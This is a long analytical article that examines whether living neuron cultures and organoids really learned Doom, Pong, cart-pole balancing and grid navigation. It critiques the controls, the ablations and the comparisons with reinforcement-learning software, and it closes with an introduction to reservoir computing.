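Even a perfect ablation would show only that the signal has to get through, not that the tissue learned. If pulses from the stimulating electrodes leak into the recording and register as spikes, as happened in a Pong pilot, the decoder receives a crude copy of the encoder's output that bypasses the neurons, and both ablations would erase that copy too.

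Cole gives two answers to the suspicion that the encoder does the learning, and Cognitive Wonderland quotes both in full in *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* One is that earlier feedback changes the cells, so the same pulses produce different spikes later in training. That is true, but it doesn't show that the cells get better at the game, and responses that keep changing make the encoder's job harder.

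His other, more interesting answer is that when he froze the encoder in testing, the reward still rose. That rules out the encoder as the source of the further gain, but not the decoder, which keeps training under the default settings. He gives no numbers and doesn't say whether this test used living cells. His comments show that he did at least some of his testing on simulated random spikes. If this test was among them, the improvement came from either the decoder or luck.

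### 601 runs without a neuron

Brian Buntz of the trade magazine R&D World took up the invitation to run the ablations. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, describes 451 episodes on a rented graphics processor and 150 more on a MacBook, all without living cells. He counted an episode as a breakthrough if its reward exceeded −600, on a scale with a floor of −1,000. The results from the graphics processor were:

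| What the decoder received | Episodes above −600 | Best episode |
|---|---|---|
| The signal left intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

On the MacBook, an intact run produced the only positive score, +160, and no run with random numbers scored above −600. The player killed nothing in any condition, so the better scores came from surviving longer.

Buntz concludes that the decoder isn't simply playing by itself, because performance drops when the structured signal disappears. That conclusion depends on what the structured signal was, since the test had no neurons to produce one. He also correctly acknowledges that a software-only test can't show that living neurons learn.

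Away from a CL1, Cole's program would normally get its spikes from Cortical Labs' simulator, and Buntz doesn't mention any other source. The simulator generates random spikes unless the user loads a recording, according to the company's notes to an early release. Neither would respond to the program's pulses. In later versions, a programmer can write a simulated culture that reacts to stimulation, but by default the function that receives the pulses does nothing, according to Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*.

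So the "intact" signal was probably noise as well. If so, the encoder's pulses had no effect on the signal the decoder received, and the decoder got no information about the game in any of the three conditions. In that case, the gap between 27% and 7% can't measure information passing through a culture or a simulation of one.

Something else must have caused it, and there are several candidates. The simulator's spikes arrive as whole numbers, often zero and sometimes two or three, while the ablation supplies fractions between 0 and 1. The early simulator also generates only one minute of activity by default, so a longer run presumably repeats that minute. Cole's code appears to draw new random numbers when PPO re-evaluates its earlier actions, so under the random ablation it evaluates each action against a different input from the one that led to it. The simulator's spikes stay the same in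 memory, which would make them easier to learn from than the ablation's noise.

Chance is another possible explanation. Buntz used 15 random seeds (starting points for the software's random choices) with ten episodes each, or about 150 episodes per condition. Performance rose sharply with some seeds and stayed flat throughout with others. Four good seeds out of 15 would be enough to produce the whole 27%. If he kept the default settings, PPO would not have updated the networks even once unless the ten episodes averaged more than 200 steps each.

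If the gap is real, it supports the opposite of Buntz's reading. When given zeros, the program presses buttons at random, and it passed the threshold 8% of the time. When given simulated noise, it passed 27% of the time, with no neurons and no information about the game. That would mean the software developed a useful habit by itself, which Cole had warned about.

### What would settle it

A comparison with the algorithm pressing the game's buttons directly is missing. The encoder has eight electrodes with which to produce seven kinds of action, so, as Cognitive Wonderland remarks, the algorithm might well play better with direct control. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the hybrid of cells and software outperformed the algorithm alone, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain what "alone" meant. If it meant one of the ablations, the algorithm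 still had to play through a connection that no longer carried its signals, which would put it at a severe disadvantage compared with controlling the game directly.

An experiment on live cells could show both whether the tissue learns and whether it helps. To test for learning, the team would train the encoder and decoder on one set of cultures and then freeze both. A second set of cultures, new to the game, would play with the frozen software. Half would receive feedback for their own hits and mistakes, and the others would receive a replay of a partner culture's feedback. The Pong experiment lacked this control. If the first half improved more, the tissue would have learned from the consequences of its play. Zhou and colleagues froze their software for the grid task but did not include the replayed feedback.

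Testing chips that contain fluid but no cells would show whether signals leak from the stimulating electrodes to the decoder. The team would need at least a dozen dishes in each half, because each dish counts as only one data point.

For the second question, PPO would train from scratch for the same number of game steps in three set-ups: through a live culture, through a computer model of a culture that responds realistically to pulses but never changes, and with direct control of the buttons. If the live culture scored no higher than the unchanging model, its plasticity would have added nothing to the score. If direct control scored highest, which seems likely, the software would have been playing Doom and the neurons would have made it play worse.

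## Can a brain organoid be trained to balance a pole?

In the Doom experiment, trainable software encoded the neurons' input and decoded their output, so the software alone could have raised the score. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole using a fixed encoder and decoder. Software chose only the training pulses, which were delivered between attempts and so couldn't directly control the pole. The approach originated in Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which tried it on flat cultures of rat neurons.

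### Choosing pulses by their results

In *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008) connected a culture of neurons to a simulated animal. A computer probed the culture with electrical pulses and moved the animal according to where on the chip the neurons responded. When the animal moved in the direction the experimenters had chosen, the computer delivered unpatterned background pulses. Otherwise, it delivered a training pattern from a pool, and patterns that preceded better movement became more likely to be used again.

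The experimenters didn't need to know how the neurons were connected, and the networks reached the desired activity within tens of minutes. In *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures*, a dissertation on the same line of research, Bakkum (2007) attributes the change to plasticity rather than a temporary after-effect of recent pulses. After two hours of training, the change stayed above baseline for 80 minutes.

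The team also ran a version of the replay test that the Pong and Doom experiments lacked. They replayed a sequence of training pulses that had worked, regardless of how the animal was moving. This produced neither significant plasticity nor the desired behaviour, so stimulation in general can't explain the result. The replay may have failed because the network was sensitive to the consequences of its activity, or because the right pattern depends on the network's state at that moment and the old sequence was out of date. Bakkum's finding that training required different patterns at different times fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

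In a companion study, *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) trained a simulated network to move an animal into a target area and keep it there. According to Yaron and colleagues, learning in the simulation depended on spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

### From the pole's angle to a push on the cart

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave organoids a standard problem from control engineering. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller has to push the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees. The team posted a preprint in December 2024 and published the paper in *Cell Reports* in February 2026.

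The organoids were cortex-like tissue grown from mouse embryonic stem cells. The team placed them on the chip when the organoids were 25 days old. Before each experiment, the software located active neurons, sent 50 pulses to each and measured how often the others fired in response. The experimenters then picked two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs in which a pulse to the input reliably made the output fire. If no attempt in the first 15 minutes lasted more than ten seconds, they picked different neurons.

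The pulse rates at the two inputs depend on the pole's angle θ:

f₁ = [7 · (0.15 − sin θ)]²

f₂ = [7 · (0.15 + sin θ)]²

The preprint prints the 7 outside the square, but the frequencies it reports are correct only if the 7 is inside. When the pole is upright, each input receives 1.1 pulses a second. When it leans 5 degrees, one input receives 2.8 and the other 0.2. At 16 degrees, the rates are 8.9 and 0.8.

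Every 200 or 300 milliseconds, the decoder counts the spikes from each of the two output neurons, smooths the counts slightly and pushes the cart towards the side with the higher count. The force is capped at 10 newtons, and a single extra spike on one side is enough to produce 8 newtons.

Part of the controller exists before any training. If the input that speeds up when the pole leans right already excites the output that pushes the cart right, the organoid has a crude reflex that works in the correct direction, and training only has to tune it. The strength of these direct connections, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance across experiments.

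### How the algorithm updates its choice

After each attempt, the software compares the average duration of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the five-attempt average is lower, the organoid receives a training signal; otherwise it receives none.

In the adaptive condition, the signal goes to two neurons from a separate pool of roughly ten. They receive pulses five milliseconds apart, and the pair of pulses repeats ten times a second for 300 milliseconds, so the whole signal amounts to about three repetitions. (Robbins and colleagues call this high-frequency stimulation, a term they use for anything above five pulses a second.)

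Each candidate for stimulation has a value V, which estimates how long the organoid balances the pole after receiving it. After an attempt that lasts R seconds, the algorithm updates the value:

V_new = V + 0.3 · (R − V) · E

E is an eligibility trace, a fading record of how recently the algorithm used that candidate. It rises by 1 with each use and shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each later step. The chance of choosing a candidate is its value divided by the sum of all the values, and no value can fall below 10.

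Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each have a value of 10 and therefore a one-in-three chance of being picked. The algorithm picks A, and the next attempt lasts 20 seconds. A's value rises to 10 + 0.3 · (20 − 10) · 1 = 13, and its chance rises to 13/33, or 39%. Later the algorithm picks B, and the attempt lasts only 11 seconds. B's value rises to 10.3. A's trace has shrunk to 0.3, so its value falls only slightly, to 13 + 0.3 · (11 − 13) · 0.3 = 12.82. The chances are now 39% for A, 31% for B and 30% for C.

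The preference is weak, and it gets weaker as the number of candidates grows. According to the preprint's main text, each pair of neurons has a value, and ten neurons make 45 pairs. Even if one pair had a value of 60 and all the others had 10, that pair would be chosen only 12% of the time. According to the methods section, the values belong to single electrodes, which would make the preference considerably stronger. If the main text is right, the "adaptive" signals would have been fairly close to random pairs.

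### What counted as success

Robbins and colleagues organised the attempts into cycles, typically 15 minutes of play followed by 45 minutes of rest. They called a cycle proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a threshold taken from the top 1% of results for simulated controllers that pushed at random. So about one attempt in ten in a proficient cycle lasted more than 20.5 seconds, and the typical attempt may have been much shorter. At 300 milliseconds per decision, 20.5 seconds is 68 decisions in a row without dropping the pole.

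The preprint covers 16 organoids, 38 experiments and more than 125 hours of recording. In most experiments, the same organoid went through two or more conditions in turn. Other experiments used adaptive training in every cycle. The third column of the table converts the percentages back into numbers of cycles.

| Training signal after a poor run | Cycles | Proficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
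| Five randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Two neurons chosen adaptively, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Two neurons chosen adaptively, in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The published figures are almost the same. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. The data that Robbins (2025) released with the paper come from 19 organoids but the same total of 432 cycles.

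Comparing 46% with 4.5% overstates the method's advantage. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* correctly reports that the 46% comes from experiments with adaptive training throughout. The team ran these after adaptive training had already done well, and the preprint has no matching experiments with random signals throughout. The fairer comparison is within the alternating experiments, 22.8% against 4.4%. That gap is still large (p = 0.001), and in the best example, one organoid went from balancing the pole for about 10 seconds to more than 60 in several adaptive cycles over 21 hours.

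The gap could also come from the number of neurons stimulated, which was five with the random signal and two with the adaptive signal. Robbins and colleagues chose five to match earlier studies, but the two conditions therefore differ in the kind of signal as well as in how the software chose it. Perhaps five pulses in a row disrupt a network that two would change only slightly. Stimulating random pairs of neurons would have been the obvious control.

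As in the Pong paper, the p-values make the results look more certain than they are, because the cycles come from only 16 organoids and good cycles tend to cluster over several hours.

### Learning, adaptation or search?

The software can't have balanced the pole by itself. The rules that turn the pole's angle into pulses and the organoid's spikes into force have no trained weights, and the training signals arrive only after the pole has fallen. If performance improved within a cycle, the organoid's responses must have changed. The evidence on this point is clearer than it is for Doom.

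The trial and error, however, happens in the algorithm, which detects when performance has slipped and records which pulses preceded a recovery. The organoid gets no consistent signal that an attempt was good or bad, since one pair of pulses may follow one poor run and a different pair the next. The algorithm changes the organoid much as a mechanic changes an engine by tuning it, and we wouldn't say the engine had learned to run smoothly. Robbins gives a similar description in the university's account: "we can take an organoid in one state and shift it into another one".

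Stimulating an organoid only when it performs poorly is also a form of search for better network states. If each signal changes the network's state somewhat, and the signals stop when the organoid does well, it will spend more time in good states even if the signals are random. Consistent with this, the random condition used the same stopping rule and did slightly better than no signal. Choosing the right neurons can explain only the further gain in the adaptive condition, and the difference between two and five neurons might explain that gain instead.

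Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who wasn't involved in the work, draws a stronger conclusion. Hengen notes that the tissue has no dopamine, body or goals, and infers that cortical tissue is intrinsically capable of adaptive computation. The tissue is evidently plastic enough for training to tune it. But an algorithm outside the tissue tracks whether things are going better or worse than expected, which is much of what dopamine does in an animal.

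No one knows what changes inside the organoid. Robbins and colleagues mention spike-timing-dependent plasticity and short-term facilitation, in which a synapse transmits more strongly for a short while after heavy use. *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* reports that, in slices of mouse cortex, pairing pulses five milliseconds apart in one order strengthened the response between two neurons, and pairing them in the reverse order weakened it. Responses between unstimulated pairs of neurons stayed stable. It is unclear whether three repetitions are enough to do this in an organoid.

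Drugs that block synaptic receptors could narrow down the possible explanations. Many forms of lasting synaptic change require the NMDA receptor, so if training stopped working when that receptor was blocked, a synaptic explanation would become more plausible. The 2024 preprint includes no such test.

### After 45 minutes of rest

After its 45-minute rest, an organoid performs at baseline again, according to UC Santa Cruz. The group therefore calls the improvement short-term learning.

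If every rest wiped out the training completely, one good cycle shouldn't predict another, yet good cycles cluster over several hours. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the network passes through longer-lasting states in which it is easier to train. Some of what carries over between cycles may also be in the computer. The preprint tracks the algorithm's values across whole experiments, so the software apparently keeps its record of useful pulses during the rest while the organoid loses its improvement. Resetting the values before each cycle would show how much of the carryover comes from the software.

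David Haussler, one of the study's senior researchers, thinks long-term improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. Older work on flat cultures suggests something simpler to try first. According to Yaron and colleagues, Potter's group found that random background pulses kept the network's own spontaneous bursts from disrupting trained connections. If bursts during the rest erase the organoids' training, light background stimulation might preserve some of it.

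### The machinery for memory in human organoids

Another possible explanation for the loss is that organoids lack the cellular machinery for lasting change. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025), Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues looked for that machinery in human organoids up to 14 weeks old, without giving them a task. Most of the team works at Johns Hopkins University, and three members, including Brett Kagan, are at Cortical Labs.

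The organoids contained proteins from both sides of the synapse and had active genes for the NMDA and AMPA receptors, which respond to glutamate, the main excitatory signalling chemical. Several immediate early genes, which switch on within minutes to hours of strong activity and help make synaptic changes last, became more active as the organoids matured. A drug that makes neurons more excitable further raised the activity of two of them, *NPAS4* and *FOS*, within two hours, so the genes respond to network activity.

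Blocking only the NMDA receptor abolished the bursts in which much of the network fires together, while blocking only the AMPA receptor reduced them. This finding would make the drug test missing from the pole study harder to interpret. If mouse organoids respond similarly, an NMDA blocker would change the network's activity as well as its plasticity, and either change could lower performance.

The most direct test of plasticity used theta-burst stimulation, which delivers short bursts of pulses in a slow rhythm and is a standard way to induce lasting synaptic change in brain tissue. The team stimulated the area around one neuron in each of ten wells, four times at 13-minute intervals, and reported both short-term and long-term strengthening and weakening. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that organoids forget because their synapses can't hold a change. If similar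 stimulation can either strengthen or weaken a connection, that also helps explain why an algorithm that finds useful pulses by trial and error might work better than a fixed pattern.

### What the pole is for

The Santa Cruz group presents its organoids as a tool for medical research, not as a step towards replacing computers. Haussler told the university that "our goal is to advance brain research and the treatment of neurological diseases", and that using lab-grown animal brain tissue to replace robotic controllers would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. The more immediate use would be to compare how well healthy and diseased tissue responds to the same training, for instance in research on Alzheimer's disease or autism. The preprint's abstract, however, mentions biological computation alongside therapy, and its discussion section describes possible future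 hybrids of living tissue and electronics.

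## Do living neurons learn faster than reinforcement-learning software?

Software that trains for long enough plays far better than any dish of neurons, and researchers at Cortical Labs don't dispute this. They claim only that neurons learn more from a small amount of practice. This is called sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves for a given number of trials. Researchers can measure it by comparing scores after a fixed number of trials, or by counting the trials each learner needs to reach a fixed score. The company's two main studies rely mostly on the first method.

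### Seventy rallies of Pong

The Pong cultures played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so Khajehnejad and colleagues gave three reinforcement-learning algorithms 70 rallies each. One, DQN, estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The other two, PPO and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), directly adjust the probability of taking each action. The team trained 150 copies of each algorithm from different random starting points and compared them with 174 sessions by human cells and 110 by mouse cells.

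Each algorithm played with three forms of input: a 40-by-40-pixel image, four numbers for the positions of the ball and paddle, and two numbers for the ball's position alone. The table lists the statistically significant differences in the last 15 minutes of play, with the software's 70 rallies stretched to the same 20-minute scale.

| Input to the software | Average hits per rally | Rallies lost without a hit | Rallies of three or more hits |
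|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Both cell types beat all three algorithms | Human cells beat PPO | Mouse cells beat PPO |
| Paddle and ball | Both cell types beat all three algorithms | Human cells beat DQN and A2C; mouse cells beat DQN | Mouse cells beat PPO |
| Ball only | Both cell types beat all three algorithms | Human cells beat all three; mouse cells beat DQN | Mouse cells beat DQN; A2C beat human cells |

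Two cell types, three algorithms and three inputs give 18 comparisons for each measure. The cultures did better than the algorithms in all 18 comparisons of average hits, the main measure, but in only eight for rallies lost without a hit. For long rallies, they did better in three and worse in one.

Only the cultures improved significantly during the session on average hits and on rallies lost without a hit, but A2C increased its share of long rallies with two of the three inputs. The human cells had the largest percentage improvement of any group, but they started badly, and a low starting score makes the same gain larger in percentage terms. With both position inputs, all three algorithms had more long rallies than the human cells in the first five minutes.

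None of the algorithms got measurably better at hitting the ball in 70 rallies, so the study compares a small improvement by the cultures with no improvement by the algorithms. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues trained the image-based algorithms for 11,000 rallies in an earlier version of the work, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), and all three kept improving. In the 2025 paper, which extends the training to tens of thousands of rallies, all three eventually overtake the cultures. At 17 seconds a rally, a culture would need about two days of uninterrupted play to complete 10,000 rallies, and there is no sign that it would benefit, since the Pong cultures seemed to start from scratch in each session.

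### What the software could see

The two position inputs were meant to make the comparison fairer, because a culture gets far less information than a 1,600-pixel image contains. But as the paper describes them, they may have left out the information a player most needs.

For the paddle-and-ball input, the software took the ball's two coordinates and the top and bottom of the paddle, then passed the algorithm only the difference between the two most recent sets of numbers. If the description is accurate, these differences gave the algorithm the speeds of the ball and paddle but not their locations, and its network was too simple to have any memory from which to work the locations out. It therefore had no way to reliably put the paddle in front of the ball.

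The ball-only input gave the ball's position as one of eight bands of the court but apparently included nothing about the paddle, whereas the cultures' electrodes encoded the ball's height relative to the paddle. With that relative signal, a player only has to move up when the ball is above the paddle and down when it is below. The task is much harder if the player knows the ball's height but not the paddle's.

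The image input also consisted of the difference between two frames, which shows a moving ball but not a stationary paddle. Khajehnejad and colleagues tried the more usual input, a stack of the last four frames, but dropped it because scores fell. They explain that the stack "failed to capture the sense of motion", which is odd, since four successive frames do show motion.

The long training runs used only the image input, so they don't show that the algorithms could have learned from the other two inputs. All three algorithms did worse as the input became sparser. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that an overload of pixels can't have slowed the software down, but missing information would explain the same pattern. A cleaner test would give each algorithm the ball's distance and its height relative to the paddle, the two numbers that the electrodes encoded.

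The result also depends on which algorithms the neurons were compared with. DQN, A2C and PPO are all model-free, meaning they learn what to do without learning to predict the game. Model-based methods, which build a model of the game and can practise inside it, typically need fewer trials, but Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any. They did test a program based on active inference, Friston's theory of perception and action, and report that it learned faster than the standard algorithms. This program also ran on silicon, so at least some of the gap comes from the learning method rather than the material.

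### Twelve settings out of 1,296

In their grid study, Zhou and colleagues gave the software a better chance, this time tuning the DQN for a short run by testing about 9,500 configurations. The cultures had 150 moves to steer towards food, with the software around them kept fixed, and the DQN had the same number of moves. The study is on the programme of this year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, according to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*.

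The 4,000-hour search for good stimulation settings used 26 cultures. In the first stage, 16 of them tested all 1,296 settings in single episodes of 30 moves. The settings were every combination of three or four values for six features: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the current, the width of each pulse, and two features that set the pace of the game. Zhou and colleagues then kept the values that tended to do well, which left 64 combinations, and ran each four times on new cultures. Five of these cultures played 150 moves in a row, and the other five played five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests in between.

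Twelve settings produced consistent learning. In the continuous game, the best cultures' average score was 1.18 times that of the best DQNs and 3.6 times that of a baseline that replaced live responses with replayed spontaneous activity. In the game with rests, the ratios were 1.25 and 5.6. Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* misreads the 1.18 and 1.25 as meaning that the cultures beat the software 18% to 25% of the time.

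Both versions of the game had the same number of moves, but the cultures did better when they could rest, and their improvement appeared only from the third episode on. Zhou and colleagues wonder whether a slower process of adaptation was involved, though they avoid the word "memory". They point out that the rests between trials were also two minutes long, so effects of one setting may have carried over into the next.

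### Learning or lucky drift?

The controls with scrambled decoding and cell-free dishes indicate that the scores depended on the tissue and on where in it the spikes occurred. But neither control rules out a combination of drift and selection. Suppose the cultures learn nothing, but their activity drifts during play, so that some come to make more correct moves and others fewer. If the researchers then select the highest-scoring runs, they will mostly get cultures that drifted towards the correct moves, and the average for those runs will rise from episode to episode. The average for the lowest-scoring runs will fall. The published figures roughly fit this pattern. The share of correct moves rises in the top 10% of runs and falls from 0.28 to 0.24 in the bottom 10%. Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall as real adaptation that happened not to suit the task, which is possible, but aimless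 drift would produce the same result.

Drift matters less if each figure averages many runs, because the drift then cancels out. The top 1% may include only a few runs. Every share of correct moves that the paper reports for this group is a whole multiple of 1/392, which is consistent with 14 runs of 28 scored moves each.

The twelve winning settings are better evidence. They are all the combinations of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two speeds of play, with everything else held constant. Luck is unlikely to have produced such a complete set if the team picked the settings one at a time, and it had less influence on the choice if the team picked them together. The settings were also shortlisted on one set of cultures and worked again on others, which makes it more plausible that they do something useful. The study still lacks a third stage, in which new cultures play with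 the twelve settings and the researchers count every run, good or bad.

The same stage would help with the comparison to DQN. Zhou and colleagues compare the top few per cent of results on each side. The average of the top 1% of a bell curve lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the overall average, so if the cultures' results vary more from run to run than the software's do, luck raises the cultures' score more. A lead of 18% or 25% is small enough for this to matter.

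### A rule with three lines

The best strategy for the grid is to turn left if the food is to the left, go forward if it is straight ahead, and turn right if it is to the right or behind. With three readings and three moves, only 27 such rules are possible, and a learner could store everything it needs in a table of nine numbers, one for the value of each move under each reading.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out such tables and hand-written rules, arguing that they can't capture the complex dynamics of learning in biological or artificial networks. That is reasonable for a study of learning dynamics, but the obvious comparison for a claim about sample efficiency is the simplest program that can learn the task. In 150 moves, a table-based learner could try each of its nine options more than 16 times. It would probably do well, but the paper gives no score for one.

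The DQN in the study was small, with eight hidden units, and was handicapped by learning from each move only once before discarding it. DQN normally stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it learns more from limited practice. The team removed this feature to match the cultures, which also experience each move only once. But the cultures had two-minute rests in which their connections could keep changing, while the software did nothing between episodes. The DQN could have replayed old moves during those rests without playing any extra moves in the game.

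The cultures also had a handicap, possibly a worse one. Turning on the spot doesn't bring the player closer to the food or strengthen the smell, so by the published formula a turn towards the food would have scored zero and triggered the same disruptive random pulses as a turn away from it. DQN can cope because it learns to value a turn for the food it leads to later. The feedback to the neurons didn't credit turns in this way, which might explain why the cultures mostly learned when to go forward.

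### Counting moves or counting hours

The DQN catches up with more practice. Zhou and colleagues report that it needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures, or at least 20 episodes (600 moves). When it trained for up to 1,000 episodes, its score levelled off at about 75% of the maximum. The cultures' scores were still rising when their five episodes ended, so no one knows where they would have levelled off.

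The comparison looks quite different when measured in hours. With the best settings, a culture takes six to 12 seconds for one move and its feedback, so 150 moves take 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests. A thousand episodes, or 30,000 moves, would take 50 to 100 hours. An ordinary computer can simulate that many moves for a network with eight hidden units in minutes at most. Khajehnejad and colleagues also ran their Pong algorithms on an ordinary quad-core processor.

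A fair comparison also counts the moves used to find the right settings. If most of the cultures played most of their assigned settings, that search used something like a million moves. The search for the DQN used a similar number, about 1.4 million if each configuration had one run of 150 moves. Counting these moves favours neither side, but it means that neither really learned the task from 150 moves. In their 2025 paper, Khajehnejad and colleagues suggested that cultures, unlike algorithms, arguably don't require such fine-tuning. That is hard to maintain after the result a year later, when only 12 of the cultures' 1,296 settings worked consistently.

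There is still a serious case for matching the number of interactions. Khajehnejad and colleagues want to know how learners compare when experience arrives at the pace of the real world, which software can't speed up. A robot can't learn by falling down stairs 10,000 times, for example. They also argue that if a culture far simpler than a small animal's brain can compete with standard algorithms on a few dozen trials, this would suggest that making artificial networks larger isn't enough to reproduce biological learning. Zhou and colleagues, more modestly, call comparisons between biological and conventional machine learning inherently difficult and use the DQN mainly to indicate how hard the task is and how much the cultures learned.

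Comparing neurons and software after the same number of interactions makes sense when interactions are slow or expensive to obtain. Pong and the grid exist only in software, which can generate interactions quickly and cheaply, while the living culture is slow and expensive. A task in the physical world would test the argument better.

Cortical Labs has taken a step in that direction with a robot dog. The company and Honda Research Institute Europe, its partner in the grid study, connected the CL1 to a physical four-legged robot as well as to the simulated grid, according to IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy*. The robot is steered to a target on a simple course by the same kind of closed loop as in the games, according to UA.News' *Robot dog with a chip based on living neurons created in Australia*. Brett Kagan calls it a simple demonstration.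 He says robots can already walk, run and do acrobatics, and the hard part is deciding where and when to act.

We can't yet conclude much about learning from the demonstration. Xataka notes that the company has published no data from it, including how many neurons took part, which sensors the robot used and how much training it needed. Presumably the robot's own software does the walking and the neurons only choose a direction, as on the grid. If so, the demonstration shows that the interface can drive a machine, but the learning problem may be no harder than it was on the grid. Ferrante Neri, a professor of machine learning at the Education University of Hong Kong who wasn't involved in the grid study, described the study to Xataka, fairly it seems, as promising evidence of learning from limited experience under these conditions and a first step towards navigation in the real world.

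### Fifteen cultures at once

In October 2026, Cortical Labs presented results from HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s, at a conference on organoid intelligence in Washington. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the CL1s as dividing tasks among themselves. The Russian site iXBT calls the results preliminary and says there is no formal study yet (*Учёные совершили прорыв в области создания объединенных в сеть компьютерных чипов*), although Xataka refers to a preprint.

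Linking seven cultures raised accuracy on a symbol-recognition test from about 80% to 99%. On a grid task, these were the scores as a share of the maximum:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 32% |
| Best single culture | 40% |
| Several cultures deciding each move together | about 70% |
| Groups of cultures specialising in parts of the task | about 80% |

Xataka complains that the company hasn't said which AI it beat. It was probably the eight-unit network from the grid study, again after 150 moves, because 40 divided by 32 is 1.25, exactly the ratio in that study. If the scale is also the same, that network would reach 75% with more practice, better than the cultures that decided together and slightly worse than the specialised groups.

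Simple voting could produce the jump from 80% to 99%, even if the cultures don't interact. Suppose seven cultures each recognise a symbol correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If there are only two symbols, the majority is right whenever at least four of the seven cultures are, which happens 97% of the time. If there are ten symbols, the wrong votes are usually split among several symbols, so the most common answer is right more than 99% of the time.

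Voting would also help in the grid study, where cultures in the best runs chose the correct move 53% of the time by the fifth episode. Fifteen independent cultures with that accuracy, voting together, would choose it more than 80% of the time. Voting is useful engineering because it makes a more reliable system out of unreliable parts. Kagan gives much the same reason for building HIVE. According to iXBT, he says a useful system can't depend on every culture working perfectly every time.

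Voting can't explain the further rise from 70% to 80% with specialised groups. According to Xataka, the company says nobody programmed the division of labour. That would be more interesting than the accuracy figures, but its significance depends on how the system combines the cultures' responses. If software learns which cultures' responses to use for which moves, the specialisation is in the software, and the cultures may only have had different biases from the start. Keeping the rule for combining responses fixed would show whether the cultures still specialise.

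The comparison with a single DQN also favors the cultures. Fifteen cultures voting on one move count as making only one move, so matching the number of moves doesn't limit how much tissue is used. A fairer comparison would use 15 DQNs, trained from different starting points on the same 150 moves and allowed to vote.

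## What can living neurons compute when only the readout is trained?

The Pong, pole-balancing and grid experiments needed the tissue itself to improve, which is hard to achieve and even more difficult to prove. Reservoir computing avoids this problem. Researchers send signals into a network of neurons, leave its connections alone and train only the readout, the software that interprets the response. (In the Doom experiment, an encoder was trained as well.) Because the neurons don't have to learn, a high score isn't evidence that they did. It can be evidence that the tissue does some useful computing, but only if the readout couldn't have done as well without it.

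### From pulses to an answer

Reservoir computing began in software. A common version, the echo state network, passes input through a large pool of randomly connected artificial units, and the liquid state machine does the same with units that fire spikes. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) replaces the simulated pool with a living culture. In such a set-up, some electrodes deliver the input as pulses and others record the neurons' activity (*Biological Reservoir Computing*, ERCIM News).

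The state r of the network at time t depends on the latest input u and on the state just before:

r_t = f(r_{t−1}, u_t)

Here f stands for whatever the tissue does to its input. Nobody needs a formula for f, but it must be nonlinear, so that two pulses together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. It also needs fading memory, meaning that recent inputs influence the response but older ones gradually stop doing so. Without the fading, the response to a pulse would depend on what the network was doing an hour earlier, and no fixed readout could decode it.

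The electrodes sample the network's state as a list of spike counts, n₁ to n_k, and the readout is a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁·n₁ + w₂·n₂ + … + w_k·n_k

To find the weights, researchers record the responses to inputs for which they know the right answer, d, and minimise the sum of (d − y)² over all these examples. If each row of a matrix N holds the spike counts for one example, and the column d holds the right answers, the best weights are

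w = (NᵀN)⁻¹ Nᵀd

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to a scatter of points. A computer can do it in one calculation.

A toy problem shows why the neurons might help. Electrodes A and B each either deliver a pulse (1) or don't (0), and the correct output is 1 if exactly one of them does. A program that outputs 1 only when the weighted sum a·A + b·B + c is above zero can't solve this. It must output 0 when there are no pulses, so c can't be positive. It must output 1 for either pulse alone, so a + c and b + c must both be positive, and so must their sum, a + b + 2c. Since c isn't positive, a + b + c is then positive too, and the program wrongly outputs 1 when both pulses arrive. The least-squares fit gives ½ for every input, so it can't distinguish one case from another.

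Now suppose the pulses go to three neurons. Neuron 1 fires when A delivers a pulse, neuron 2 fires when B does, and neuron 3, which has a high threshold, fires only when both A and B do.

| Pulses | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

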